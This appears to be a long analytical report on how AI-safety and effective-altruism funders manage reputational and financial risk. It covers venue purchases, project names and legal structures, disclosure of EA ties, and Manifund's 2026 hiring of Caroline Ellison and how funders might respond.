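Wytham Abbey's main reputational problem was the purchase itself. The building looked extravagant from the day the charity bought it, and excellent workshops could not change that. Lighthaven looks less grand, and its reputational risk comes from its guests. This risk is harder to predict because any booking can bring a new controversy, but Lightcone can reduce it, for example by agreeing on rules with organisers in advance.

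The funders' exposure differs too. Open Philanthropy was the main donor to Wytham Abbey and also to much of the field, so embarrassment over the venue affected hundreds of its other grantees. Tallinn is also an important funder of AI safety, but he lent most of the money for Lighthaven through a company. The loan gives him a claim on the property, so he has a good chance of getting much of the money back, though the *Guardian* still connected him to the venue when it reported the loan.

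### Questions to ask before funding a venue

A funder can answer most of these questions in a week or two, a short time compared with the years it may own a building.

- What would the building fetch if the owner had to sell within a year? The funder should get this figure from an independent valuer and check whether the grant would still be worth making at half of it.
- How many events would it take to match the cost of renting, and how many did the expected users hold last year? Promises from friendly organisations are weaker evidence than signed bookings.
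- If funding fell by half, would the venue still have enough events? A higher funding bar reduces both the number of events and what the funder will pay for each, while most of the running costs stay the same.
- Would the groups meant to use the venue mind being seen there? It is best to ask them before the purchase, and to ask other grantees whether they would mind sharing a funder with it.
- Can the owner publish the price and the reasons on the day of the purchase? If the funder would be uncomfortable with that, it should work out why before it pays.
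- Who decides which events and speakers to accept, and does the owner subsidise any of them? A written policy is easier to defend than a decision made after a reporter calls.
- Does anyone assessing the grant sit on the recipient's board?

Some people now want a version of Lighthaven in Washington, for policy staff who need to learn about AI quickly. The June 2026 plan is to look for a building such as a disused church, with about 12,000 square feet of space. Its author estimates that the venue could support itself on two of its three planned sources of income, even at 60–70% occupancy. The financial questions are much the same as for the other two venues, but the likely guests face a greater risk to their reputations. A congressional aide has more to lose than a Berkeley blogger from being seen at a building known for EA or the rationality community, especially since the administration began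 attacking EA by name.

The plan's author thinks Washington is more open to unusual ideas than people in Berkeley believe, and would rather be open about the venue's ties to the community than present it as neutral. That may be right, and a funder could test it cheaply by paying for a dozen events in rented rooms, under the same name and with the same hosts, and recording which offices send someone a second time.

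## Choosing names and legal structures that limit exposure

A founder who expects trouble from an association with EA can leave EA out of the project's name, set up a separate legal entity, look for unrelated funders or publish the ties. Each choice limits a different harm. A separate entity protects the project's money from claims against affiliated organisations, and a name without EA can prevent someone who knows EA only by name from turning the project down. Anyone who looks can still find a shared funder, so most projects should choose the name that best describes their work and say who pays for it.

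| Choice | Harm it mainly limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an EA name | Loss of donors and recruits within EA; accusations of hiding | Full exposure to attacks on the label |
| Use an AI safety name | Quick refusals by students, hosts and officials who dislike EA | Less support from EA; looks evasive if the ties are hidden |
| Separate the legal entity | Legal claims and regulators' inquiries | A board, accounts and lawyers of its own |
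| Add unrelated funders | Loss of most income when one funder leaves | Staff time, and exposure to the new funders' scandals |
| Disclose ties prominently | A later story about concealment | Some people turn away at the start |

### How the public responds to the labels

Rethink Priorities ran three pilot experiments on labels and descriptions. In the most relevant one, about 1,200 British adults read the names and short descriptions of several causes and ideas, then rated each on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, and effective giving 5.65. EA scored about the same as effective giving. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, scored lowest, at 4.75.

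The advantage of the term "AI safety" is modest. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 61% of people would rate AI safety above effective giving, where 50% would mean no preference, and that 78% would rate it above longtermism.

Another of the experiments suggests why the EA name does poorly with strangers. About 2,100 American adults saw names, descriptions, or both. People liked EA less when they saw only the name, apparently because more of them stayed neutral about a phrase they didn't understand. "Longtermism" did badly with or without a description. The experiment did not include "AI safety".

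Mentioning extinction may be a bigger handicap than mentioning EA. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. Renaming might therefore help a project with "existential risk" in its name more than one with "effective altruism" in its name, although the paper tested messages rather than names.

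Founders shouldn't rely on their own guesses about these choices. Rethink Priorities opened six prediction markets on its results, and traders got four wrong. For instance, they gave effective giving a 72% chance of beating AI safety.

The experiments are a limited guide to naming a project. In the British one, everybody rated all the items together, which invites comparisons that people don't make when they see a single name. People who like an idea also may not apply for a fellowship or agree to host a fellow. A training programme could learn more by advertising the same course under two names to random halves of an audience and counting the applications for each.

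### Keeping the EA name

The Centre for Effective Altruism has kept its name through the FTX scandal and the 2026 political campaign. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that the attention was a chance to open up because "people are curious to learn about us now", eNCA reports. Another name would be odd for an organisation whose job is to support the movement. An EA name also helps a course that recruits mostly through EA student groups, because its applicants trust the name, but it is much less useful and much riskier for a policy fellowship that needs the cooperation of Republican offices.

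When a project drops the EA label, it hurts the reputation of those who keep it. When Anthropic's ties to EA came up on the EA Forum in 2025, several users described a tragedy of the commons, in which organisations take money and staff from the movement but each has a reason not to say so. As a result, the people who would improve the movement's reputation are no longer associated with it.

A scandal at one organization can also damage the movement associated with it. Bankman-Fried used EA heavily to promote himself, so his fall hurt EA badly. One forum contributor defended Anthropic's distance from EA by arguing that a company that never advertises its links to the movement will do it less damage if the company disgraces itself. A funder that cares about the whole field should probably welcome a risky company's decision to avoid the EA label, but has less reason to welcome the same decision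 from a well-run charity.

### Taking an AI safety name

BlueDot's AI safety course grew out of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that an EA group in Cambridge, England, ran. Students at Harvard and MIT run AI safety groups that have their own names and are separate from the EA groups. Newcomers can tell from such names what a group does, and students interested in AI don't have to take a position on malaria nets or shrimp welfare.

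There is a good case that these names are accurate, because many newcomers now reach AI safety without going through EA, and an EA name would be misleading for them.

It is unclear how much the names help. No group seems to have published its application numbers from before and after a name change, and the release of ChatGPT would make such figures hard to interpret anyway.

People are also starting to avoid the label "AI safety". According to Olvera, many people who work on chips, cybersecurity or export controls would rather not be described that way. The US government has already removed "safety" from the name of its AI testing centre. A name that describes particular work, such as testing models or securing data centres, should stay usable for longer than the name of any movement, but it is harder to keep if the project changes direction.

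### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) gives several reasons. The organisation now worked with many donors, but outsiders still thought it was the same as Good Ventures. People also confused it with better-known organisations. "Open" had stood partly for unusual transparency, such as publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which became impractical as the organisation grew. In the new name, "co" refers to working with donors and grantees, and "efficient" refers to cost-effectiveness.

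The explanation doesn't mention EA, and there is little evidence that EA's reputation was the real reason. The leadership team debated the name in February 2025, more than two years after FTX failed and well before the administration began attacking EA by name. It decided to keep the old name unless it found one it loved, which suggests that the organisation felt no urgent need to distance itself from its past.

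A funder that changes its name gives up some recognition. After Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, the blog Astral Codex Ten joked about spending $5 billion on a great reputation and then changing your name "so that nobody knows who you are anymore". But Open Philanthropy had little recognition to lose among the general public. In the 2025 survey by Rethink Priorities, 4% of American adults said they had heard of it, compared with 59% for the Gates Foundation.

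The new name has not stopped the criticism. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political donors and advocacy groups, still gives an old name at the start of its entry. It also complains that the announcement left out Open Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit Cari Tuna had formed in late 2024. Ten months after the change, a conservative news outlet described Coefficient Giving as part of Moskovitz's "effective altruism" network.

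This isn't a failure if the purpose was to attract donors who had thought Open Philanthropy worked only for Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient announced the change openly and says "formerly Open Philanthropy" where relevant, so nobody can fairly accuse it of hiding. Its new website names each fund's donors if they agree, but it lists featured grants by fund instead of in one central database, which probably makes it harder to track grants across causes.

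### Separating the legal entity

In December 2023, *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* announced that Effective Ventures would turn the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and its other projects into independent organisations. Effective Ventures said that sharing a charity had made it easier to start projects, but that FTX had made the drawbacks of centralisation much more obvious. It expected the separation to take one to two years.

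Sharing a legal entity had caused considerable problems, because one charity's legal troubles affected every project inside it. With its own board, Giving What We Can could have sought its own legal advice about whether to pause its campaigns after FTX collapsed, and might well have continued them.

Giving What We Can (2024) finished separating in August 2024 and reported that it was already seeing some benefits from controlling its own operations. 80,000 Hours (2025) finished in May 2025, about 17 months after the announcement, and called the transition complex. It now consists of two British entities with separate boards. A nonprofit company runs the website, podcast and advice service, and a registered charity handles donations.

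A small project may not be able to afford a separate legal entity. If the accounting, insurance and legal work cost $100,000 a year, that would be 2% of a $5 million budget but a third of a $300,000 one. The small project would do better to join an organisation that holds money for several groups, after checking its accounts and asking which other groups it hosts.

Separate entities also need names that people can tell apart. When Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, it was then called the Centre for Effective Altruism, and so was one of its projects. Anyone who read about the purchase could easily blame the project, which ran EA conferences and supported student groups. The parent charity later changed its name to avoid this confusion.

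Legal separation does much less to protect reputation. In the 2024 exchange about Good Ventures' cuts, Oliver Habryka suggested that any new donor giving more than about $200 million should have its own grantmaking organisation, because Open Philanthropy's staff would otherwise keep protecting Moskovitz's interests. Moskovitz replied that FTX had been another foundation, and that this "didn't insulate me from reputation risks either". Good Ventures did not control the FTX Foundation, but outsiders still linked the two because they were part of the same movement.

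### Adding unrelated funders

Moskovitz also said that his apparent power over Open Philanthropy came from its lack of other donors, not his legal position, and that he would be happy to leave its board. Funders have power over most grantees for the same reason. A project with an independent board and one funder is still likely to do what the funder wants, and outsiders will assume that it does.

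GiveWell separated from Open Philanthropy in 2017, with its own staff, money and board, and it caps the support it takes from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell 2017). If both withdrew, GiveWell would have to cut or replace at most a fifth of its operating budget. Few AI safety groups could adopt such a cap today, because no other funder is large enough to supply the remaining 80%.

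A project can look more independent than it is when its funders share a donor. Suppose a project gets 60% of its income from Coefficient and 40% from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz is supplying about 45% of that fund's expected giving for 2026. If the same share applies to the fund's grant to this project, and Coefficient's grant comes entirely from Good Ventures, about 78% of the project's income depends on Moskovitz and Tuna. A funder should trace the money back to the original donors before it calls a project diversified.

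More funders also mean more chances of a scandal. Suppose each funder has a 2% chance of disgrace in a given year. With one funder, the project has a 2% chance of losing all its income. With five equal and independent funders, it has almost a 10% chance of losing at least a fifth of its income, but less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing more than half. The average loss is the same either way. Having five funders is far safer for an organisation that has to pay salaries, but it will have to explain an embarrassing donor about five times as often. If the funders all share the same label, their risks aren't independent and the protection is weaker.

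New donors have so far helped other causes more than AI safety. Coefficient Giving (2025) has turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can join, and offers advice to anyone who wants to give more than $250,000 a year. Outside donors had given over $300 million on its recommendation by the time it changed its name, mostly for global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

Finding donors costs money, which grants often don't cover. One contributor to the 2024 exchange pointed out that sales and marketing may make up 20–60% of a growing business's costs, while funders tend to give a nonprofit roughly what its work costs. Habryka said he had built Lightspeed Grants to let more donors fund such work. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for its development and that Open Philanthropy staff had discouraged him from working on it. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear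 it. A main funder that wants its grantees to depend on it less could add a fundraiser's salary to the grant.

### When distance looks like evasion

Besides choosing a neutral name, Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from effective altruism (EA). Its president, Daniela Amodei, told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and called the term a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that EA was not a theme of the organisation.

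Forum users responded with a list of ties. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and had once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later married Daniela Amodei. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that can help choose Anthropic's board. Some users called the interview dishonest. An Anthropic employee who identifies with EA thought the quotations were misleading by themselves, but added that it is very hard to look good when a journalist picks the most awkward things you have said.

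Anthropic's distance from EA did not persuade the company's opponents. The memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 called its links to EA "The Anthropic knot", according to Curi and Caputo. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, described its newly rich employees as effective altruists "hiding in plain sight", or at least curious about EA. A firmer denial won't satisfy a critic who takes denial as a sign of hiding. These writers are hostile, though, and the distance may have worked better with customers who had no opinion of EA.

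People can have honest reasons to decline the EA label. The forum post *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* argues that people became needlessly cagey about EA after the scandal, but many commenters gave other explanations. Some had lost faith in the movement's leaders. One suggested that people at Anthropic strongly disagree with much of what EA says about AI, including whether anyone should be trying to build such powerful systems. Another compared using the label to telling someone who has only met Mormons that you are a Christian, which is true but likely to mislead. One commenter admitted that these reasons were hard to tell apart from worry about status and future jobs.

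A supporter of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, described a better way to handle a connection to EA. The supporter uses the EA label less than before because PauseAI welcomes people who don't share EA's principles, but still explains the connection and endorses the principles whenever somebody asks. Using the label less reflects a real difference in aims, and reporters can't expose a connection that the supporter already acknowledges.

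A funder therefore learns more from a founder's answer to a direct question about ties to EA than from the organization's name. A good answer would be "Two of us used to run an EA group, Coefficient pays for a third of our work, and we hire people who disagree with both." If someone with a long record on the EA Forum says "I don't really know much about EA", the funder should worry, whatever its own opinion of EA.

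### When to disclose

Staying silent about EA ties keeps more partners only if the ties are unlikely to be exposed. Suppose a fellowship works with 100 offices. If it discloses its ties at the start, 10 offices will refuse to take part. If it says nothing, all 100 will join, but 30 will leave if a reporter reveals the ties, because they feel deceived or have to answer for the decision. Silence then loses fewer offices on average only if the chance of exposure is below one in three. For a group whose main funder publishes its grants, the chance over several years is surely higher, especially while politicians and journalists are looking for such links.

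The numbers are invented, and a fellowship could replace them by asking a few friendly offices what they would do. Some would probably say they don't care. The calculation also leaves out the harm to other fellowships with the same funder, and that harm makes silence worse from the funder's point of view.

Disclosure has to be easy to find to have this effect. Since 2017, GiveWell has had a page about its relationship with Coefficient Giving, updated in December 2025, that explains their shared history, what they now keep separate and the limit on support. An AI safety project could do the same in half a page, naming its largest funders, the share of its funding each provides, any board members it shares with them, and any earlier name. It should send the page to prospective hosts and partners before they sign anything.

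## Responding when a scandal breaks: Manifund's hiring of Caroline Ellison

On 11 September 2026 Manifund, the website where donors and regrantors fund AI safety and other projects, announced that Caroline Ellison had joined its staff. Ellison used to run Alameda Research, the hedge fund that received FTX customers' money, and had left prison that year. The Centre for Effective Altruism soon withdrew some of its support, and Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, said the hire might end the organisation. Manifund was still operating later in the autumn, but had only a few months' money of its own. In a case like this, a funder should make sure that grantees can get the money already promised to them before deciding what to do about the organisation.

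### The hire and the pseudonym

Ellison had pleaded guilty to fraud and conspiracy, according to *Where Is Caroline Ellison Now?* (Derschowitz, 2026), and was sentenced to two years in prison. Piancey says she was released in January 2026. She began a work trial at Manifund on 13 July and joined full-time on 10 August. During this time, she published articles and helped users under the name "Carol".

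Chen gave his reasons in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (2026), which he co-wrote with Ellison. He believed in redemption, and thought Ellison deserved a chance because she had admitted her faults, worked to repay creditors and served her sentence. He also thought she was good at the job. She had built a tool that found several transactions, worth five or six figures, that were wrongly recorded in Manifund's database. He also felt "a keen debt" to the FTX Future Fund, which had paid for the retreat that drew him into EA and the conference where he met his wife. In an unfinished essay, Chen also recalls the fund's investment in Manifold Markets.

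A reader called Electrace replied that most of these reasons were personal, and asked whether Chen had advertised the job or considered anyone else. The question was fair, since by Chen's own account Ellison had approached him at a festival and asked about joining. Gratitude to FTX's charity is a poor reason to hire someone, and Ellison could have had a second chance in a job that didn't involve donors' money.

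Piancey thought the hire looked especially bad while Manifund was fighting the FTX estate's claim for $1.5 million. Ellison had sat on the board of the FTX Foundation, the Future Fund's parent body, so either side in the lawsuit might want her evidence. Manifund needed a lawyer's advice on that before the work trial began.

Chen apologised for the "minor deception" of the pseudonym but still thought it justified. Ellison explained that she hadn't wanted a public announcement in case she lost the job a month later. That is a good reason for secrecy during the four-week trial, but Manifund kept the pseudonym for 32 days after she became a permanent employee. Chen could have told the main donors in confidence at any point.

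### The objections

Cate Hall, another commenter, predicted that the hire would harm "all sorts of EA orgs that will take collateral damage". Chen later argued that Manifund was a small part of EA, estimating that it had moved about $10 million in a year when EA as a whole moved between $1 billion and $10 billion. He had not expected anyone to think the hire represented the movement. But press attention doesn't depend much on a charity's budget, and Ellison was far more famous than Manifund.

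Many AI safety groups had dealings with Manifund before the hire. Manifund runs Mox, a coworking and events space in San Francisco. In March, Manifund's *The Fox Says* (2026) counted 15 private offices at Mox and 19 partner organisations, including MATS and Redwood Research. Manifund also administers ACX Grants, and the blogger Scott Alexander selects the recipients, according to Manifund's *ACX Grants 2025*. Nothing suggests that any of these groups had a say in the hire.

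The most important response came from Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who had led the American half of Effective Ventures through the FTX crisis. Robinson believed in second chances and had once briefly managed a criminal justice grant programme. But he thought the trust of a community someone has harmed "has to be earned, not simply extended", and that Ellison had moved far too quickly from prison to a job with influence over finances. His organisation would stop giving Manifund a platform through its programmes, such as recruiting booths at events, "for the foreseeable future".

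Robinson's objection was only partly about reputation. He wrote that a recent conviction for financial fraud would rule anyone out of a finance job at his organisation, whatever the publicity. He also complained that Chen and Ellison had on their own made a decision that affected many others. Moving Ellison to work that didn't involve money would have addressed much of his concern about trust, but journalists could still have linked her to the rest of EA.

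The response was narrower than a ban, which is how Toon (2026) described it in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*. Robinson did not ask donors or grantees to leave, and he acknowledged that Manifund was free to make its own hiring decisions. Chen called the response "entirely reasonable".

### How Manifund has fared

The day after the announcement, Chen wrote on X that "this might be lights out for Manifund". Toon reported "catastrophic fallout" based on that post and Robinson's statement, but named no donor who had withdrawn money and no grantee who had left. Chen gave no figure for lost donations in his later forum comments. He was still advertising an event at Mox for 20–21 November, so Manifund had not closed immediately.

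Manifund's finances were weak for other reasons. Chen estimated that it held $6–8 million, but most of that was in donors' accounts or set aside for particular projects. About $400,000 was unrestricted, and he expected it to last only three to six months, mainly because of the cost of running Mox. This implies that Manifund was spending roughly $67,000 to $133,000 a month more than it earned.

Losing donors would make this worse, but not by much at first. Manifund charges a 5% fee when it matches donors with projects. If it moves $10 million a year and loses half of that, its income falls by about $21,000 a month. A six-month reserve would then last about four and a half months, and a three-month reserve would run out less than two weeks early. Losing a fifth of Mox's projected revenue would have about the same effect.

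The FTX estate's claim is a larger threat, at nearly four times Manifund's unrestricted money. Chen was considering a large personal donation to help resolve it. He worried that most people would still not want to work with Manifund even if it repaid everything. He wrote about Ellison's future role as undecided.

In at least one visible case, the scandal spilled over to another funder. In November, Jacobin put a photograph of Ellison, with a caption about the Manifund hire, at the top of its article on EA's spending. Much of the article's evidence is about Coefficient Giving, which, according to Chen, has never given Manifund a grant. The photograph linked Coefficient to a decision it had no part in. But the article would probably have appeared without the hire, and no one knows whether the photograph changed any reader's opinion.

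Other events make the wider harm very hard to measure. The Trump administration stepped up its attacks on EA within days of the announcement, and Forlini and Toon published their articles about the two controversies on the same day. In November, Netflix's *The Altruists* dramatised the fall of FTX, with Ellison as a main character. A donor who left an EA-linked group that winter could have been reacting to any of these.

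The harm to Manifund itself should be easier to measure, because Manifund publishes its data. A difference-in-differences analysis could compare how donations through Manifund and through similar EA-linked platforms changed after 11 September. This would help to separate the effect of the hire from that of the political attacks.

### What a funder should do, in order

A funder with money at Manifund needed to know within a day or two whether Ellison could send payments or change account balances, who besides Chen had approved the hire, and how much of the money in the bank was owed to grantees. It also needed to know whether Ellison's five-year trading ban, which Toon's article links to, limited what she could do. The announcement invited readers to inspect Manifund's finances and Ellison's changes to its code, which is more openness than most charities offer, but it didn't say whether she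 could move money.

Asking these questions privately signals very little. A public statement that the funder is "reviewing the situation" may lead other donors to expect bad news, so the funder should usually wait to make one until it has something to tell them.

*Protecting money in transit.* Money in transit has left the donor but not yet reached a grantee. Manifund holds a lot of it because donors can pay into accounts or regrantors' budgets before anyone chooses a project. If Manifund closed before paying out a grant, a researcher counting on it could lose several months' salary.

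Nothing suggests that anyone has misused this money. But Manifund faces a claim larger than its unrestricted funds, and whether a creditor could reach the donors' accounts would depend on the terms of the gifts. A funder should ask a lawyer about this, help grantees withdraw what they are due, and send new grants directly or through another charity. The lawyer should also consider the risk of a clawback if Manifund later went bankrupt.

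Other people may read a change in payment route as a judgement on the grantees, so the funder should say that it isn't. The funder could also promise to replace any lost grants. If the chance of losing $500,000 in grants is 5%, the promise has an expected cost of $25,000, which is small compared with the worry it would prevent.

*Decide about the organisation.* With the grantees safe, the funder has time to choose between three broad responses.

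| Response | What it signals | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut ties | The funder no longer trusts the managers | Someone has misused money, or the managers won't answer questions | Useful work may stop, and the managers have less reason to change |
| Set conditions | The project is worth funding if it changes | The managers can fix the problem | Someone has to check that they do |
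| Stand by the project | The funder accepts the decision or thinks it was the project's to make | The facts are clear and the objection is mainly about publicity | The funder shares the blame if something else goes wrong |

Setting conditions would have suited most of Manifund's donors. They could have asked Chen to keep Ellison away from payments, have an outside accountant check the donors' balances, and agree on a plan for the lawsuit. Chen would probably have accepted some of these conditions, since he hoped to work with Ellison "in a capacity that is endorsed by the community and the world".

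The Centre for Effective Altruism's response was also proportionate, because losing a recruiting booth does little harm to Manifund's grantees. But Robinson didn't say in the statement what Manifund would have to do to get the booths back, beyond earning trust. A funder that wants a project to change should say which changes would be enough.

Cutting off Manifund completely would have done more harm, because few other funders make small first grants as quickly. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, four of its regrantors gave the research group Timaeus its initial funding of $143,000 in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with another group and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient had ever made. Manifund chose this example for a fundraising appeal, so it is hardly typical.

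A funder that stands by a project does best to say so publicly. If it keeps funding the project without comment, a reporter who finds the grant will reasonably assume that the funder approves. A funder that has never supported the project doesn't need to comment.

### Preparing before a scandal

Chen's opinions about FTX were public long before the hire. In the 2025 podcast *Austin Chen on Winning and SBF*, he argued that people had been unwise to demonise Bankman-Fried, who should be "freed and put back to work". A funder who knew about the podcast could have expected Chen to judge people from FTX much more leniently than most donors would, though nobody could have predicted from it that Manifund would hire Ellison.

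*Disclosure duties* are the least burdensome protection. A grant agreement could require a project to tell its funder, in confidence, before it gives anyone with a recent fraud conviction a job involving money. The same clause could cover lawsuits and regulators' inquiries. Under such a clause, Ellison could have kept her pseudonym during the trial, and donors would have had two months to raise objections or move their money.

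Conflict-of-interest rules need somebody independent to apply them. Chen wrote that before Ellison joined, the people behind Manifund were "just me". A rule that he should step aside from decisions involving people he felt indebted to would have been useless unless someone else could decide. A funder could ask a very small organisation to have one outside board member with the power to approve senior hires.

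Effective Ventures is an example of incomplete reform after a scandal. In *EV updates*, Robinson (2023) listed stricter checks on donors and more legal staff among the charity's improvements, and planned to share them for others to use. Kagan explained that during the crisis, interim chief executives handled the legal response and the charity's structure, while the heads of projects such as Giving What We Can continued to run them. This was sensible, because a lawsuit can otherwise take up most of a manager's year, as it did at Lightcone.

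Changes to the board did less to remove conflicts of interest. The Nonlinear Library, which republishes forum posts as audio, carried the announcement that Claire Zabel and Tasha McCauley were leaving the British board. Both had wanted to leave about a year earlier but stayed to help the charity through the aftermath of FTX. One of their replacements was Eli Rose, who, like Zabel, had worked on grants at Open Philanthropy, the charity's main funder. A funder that wants an independent board should check where the new members work as well as whether the old ones have left.

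*Reserves against repayment* would have helped Manifund but are expensive. Manifund had already passed most of its $500,000 Future Fund grant on to charities, including about $61,000 to GiveWell and $38,000 to the LTFF, and offered to return the rest. If it settled the whole $1.5 million claim at the same rate as Lightcone, it would owe about $610,000 before legal fees, well over its unrestricted money. Few small charities can keep that much in the bank. A large funder could instead keep one reserve for all its grantees, since they are unlikely to need it at the same time unless a shared donor collapses, as FTX did. The reserve should therefore be larger if several grantees share a risky donor.

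*An independent investigation* is easier to arrange if the project and funder have already agreed who can order one. The Centre for Effective Altruism learned this from its handling of a 2024 complaint by an employee about a colleague. The complaint included inappropriate material and disclosed that the colleague had been sexually assaulted. Staff treated it as a routine personnel matter, and the organisation investigated only after the colleague went to its legal team in August 2025. Robinson apologised and wrote that it should have acted sooner, without her having to ask. A grant agreement can prevent some of this delay by letting any board member or major funder appoint an outside investigator. It should also require the project to publish the main findings, without private details, because donors have little reason to trust an investigation whose results only the managers have seen.
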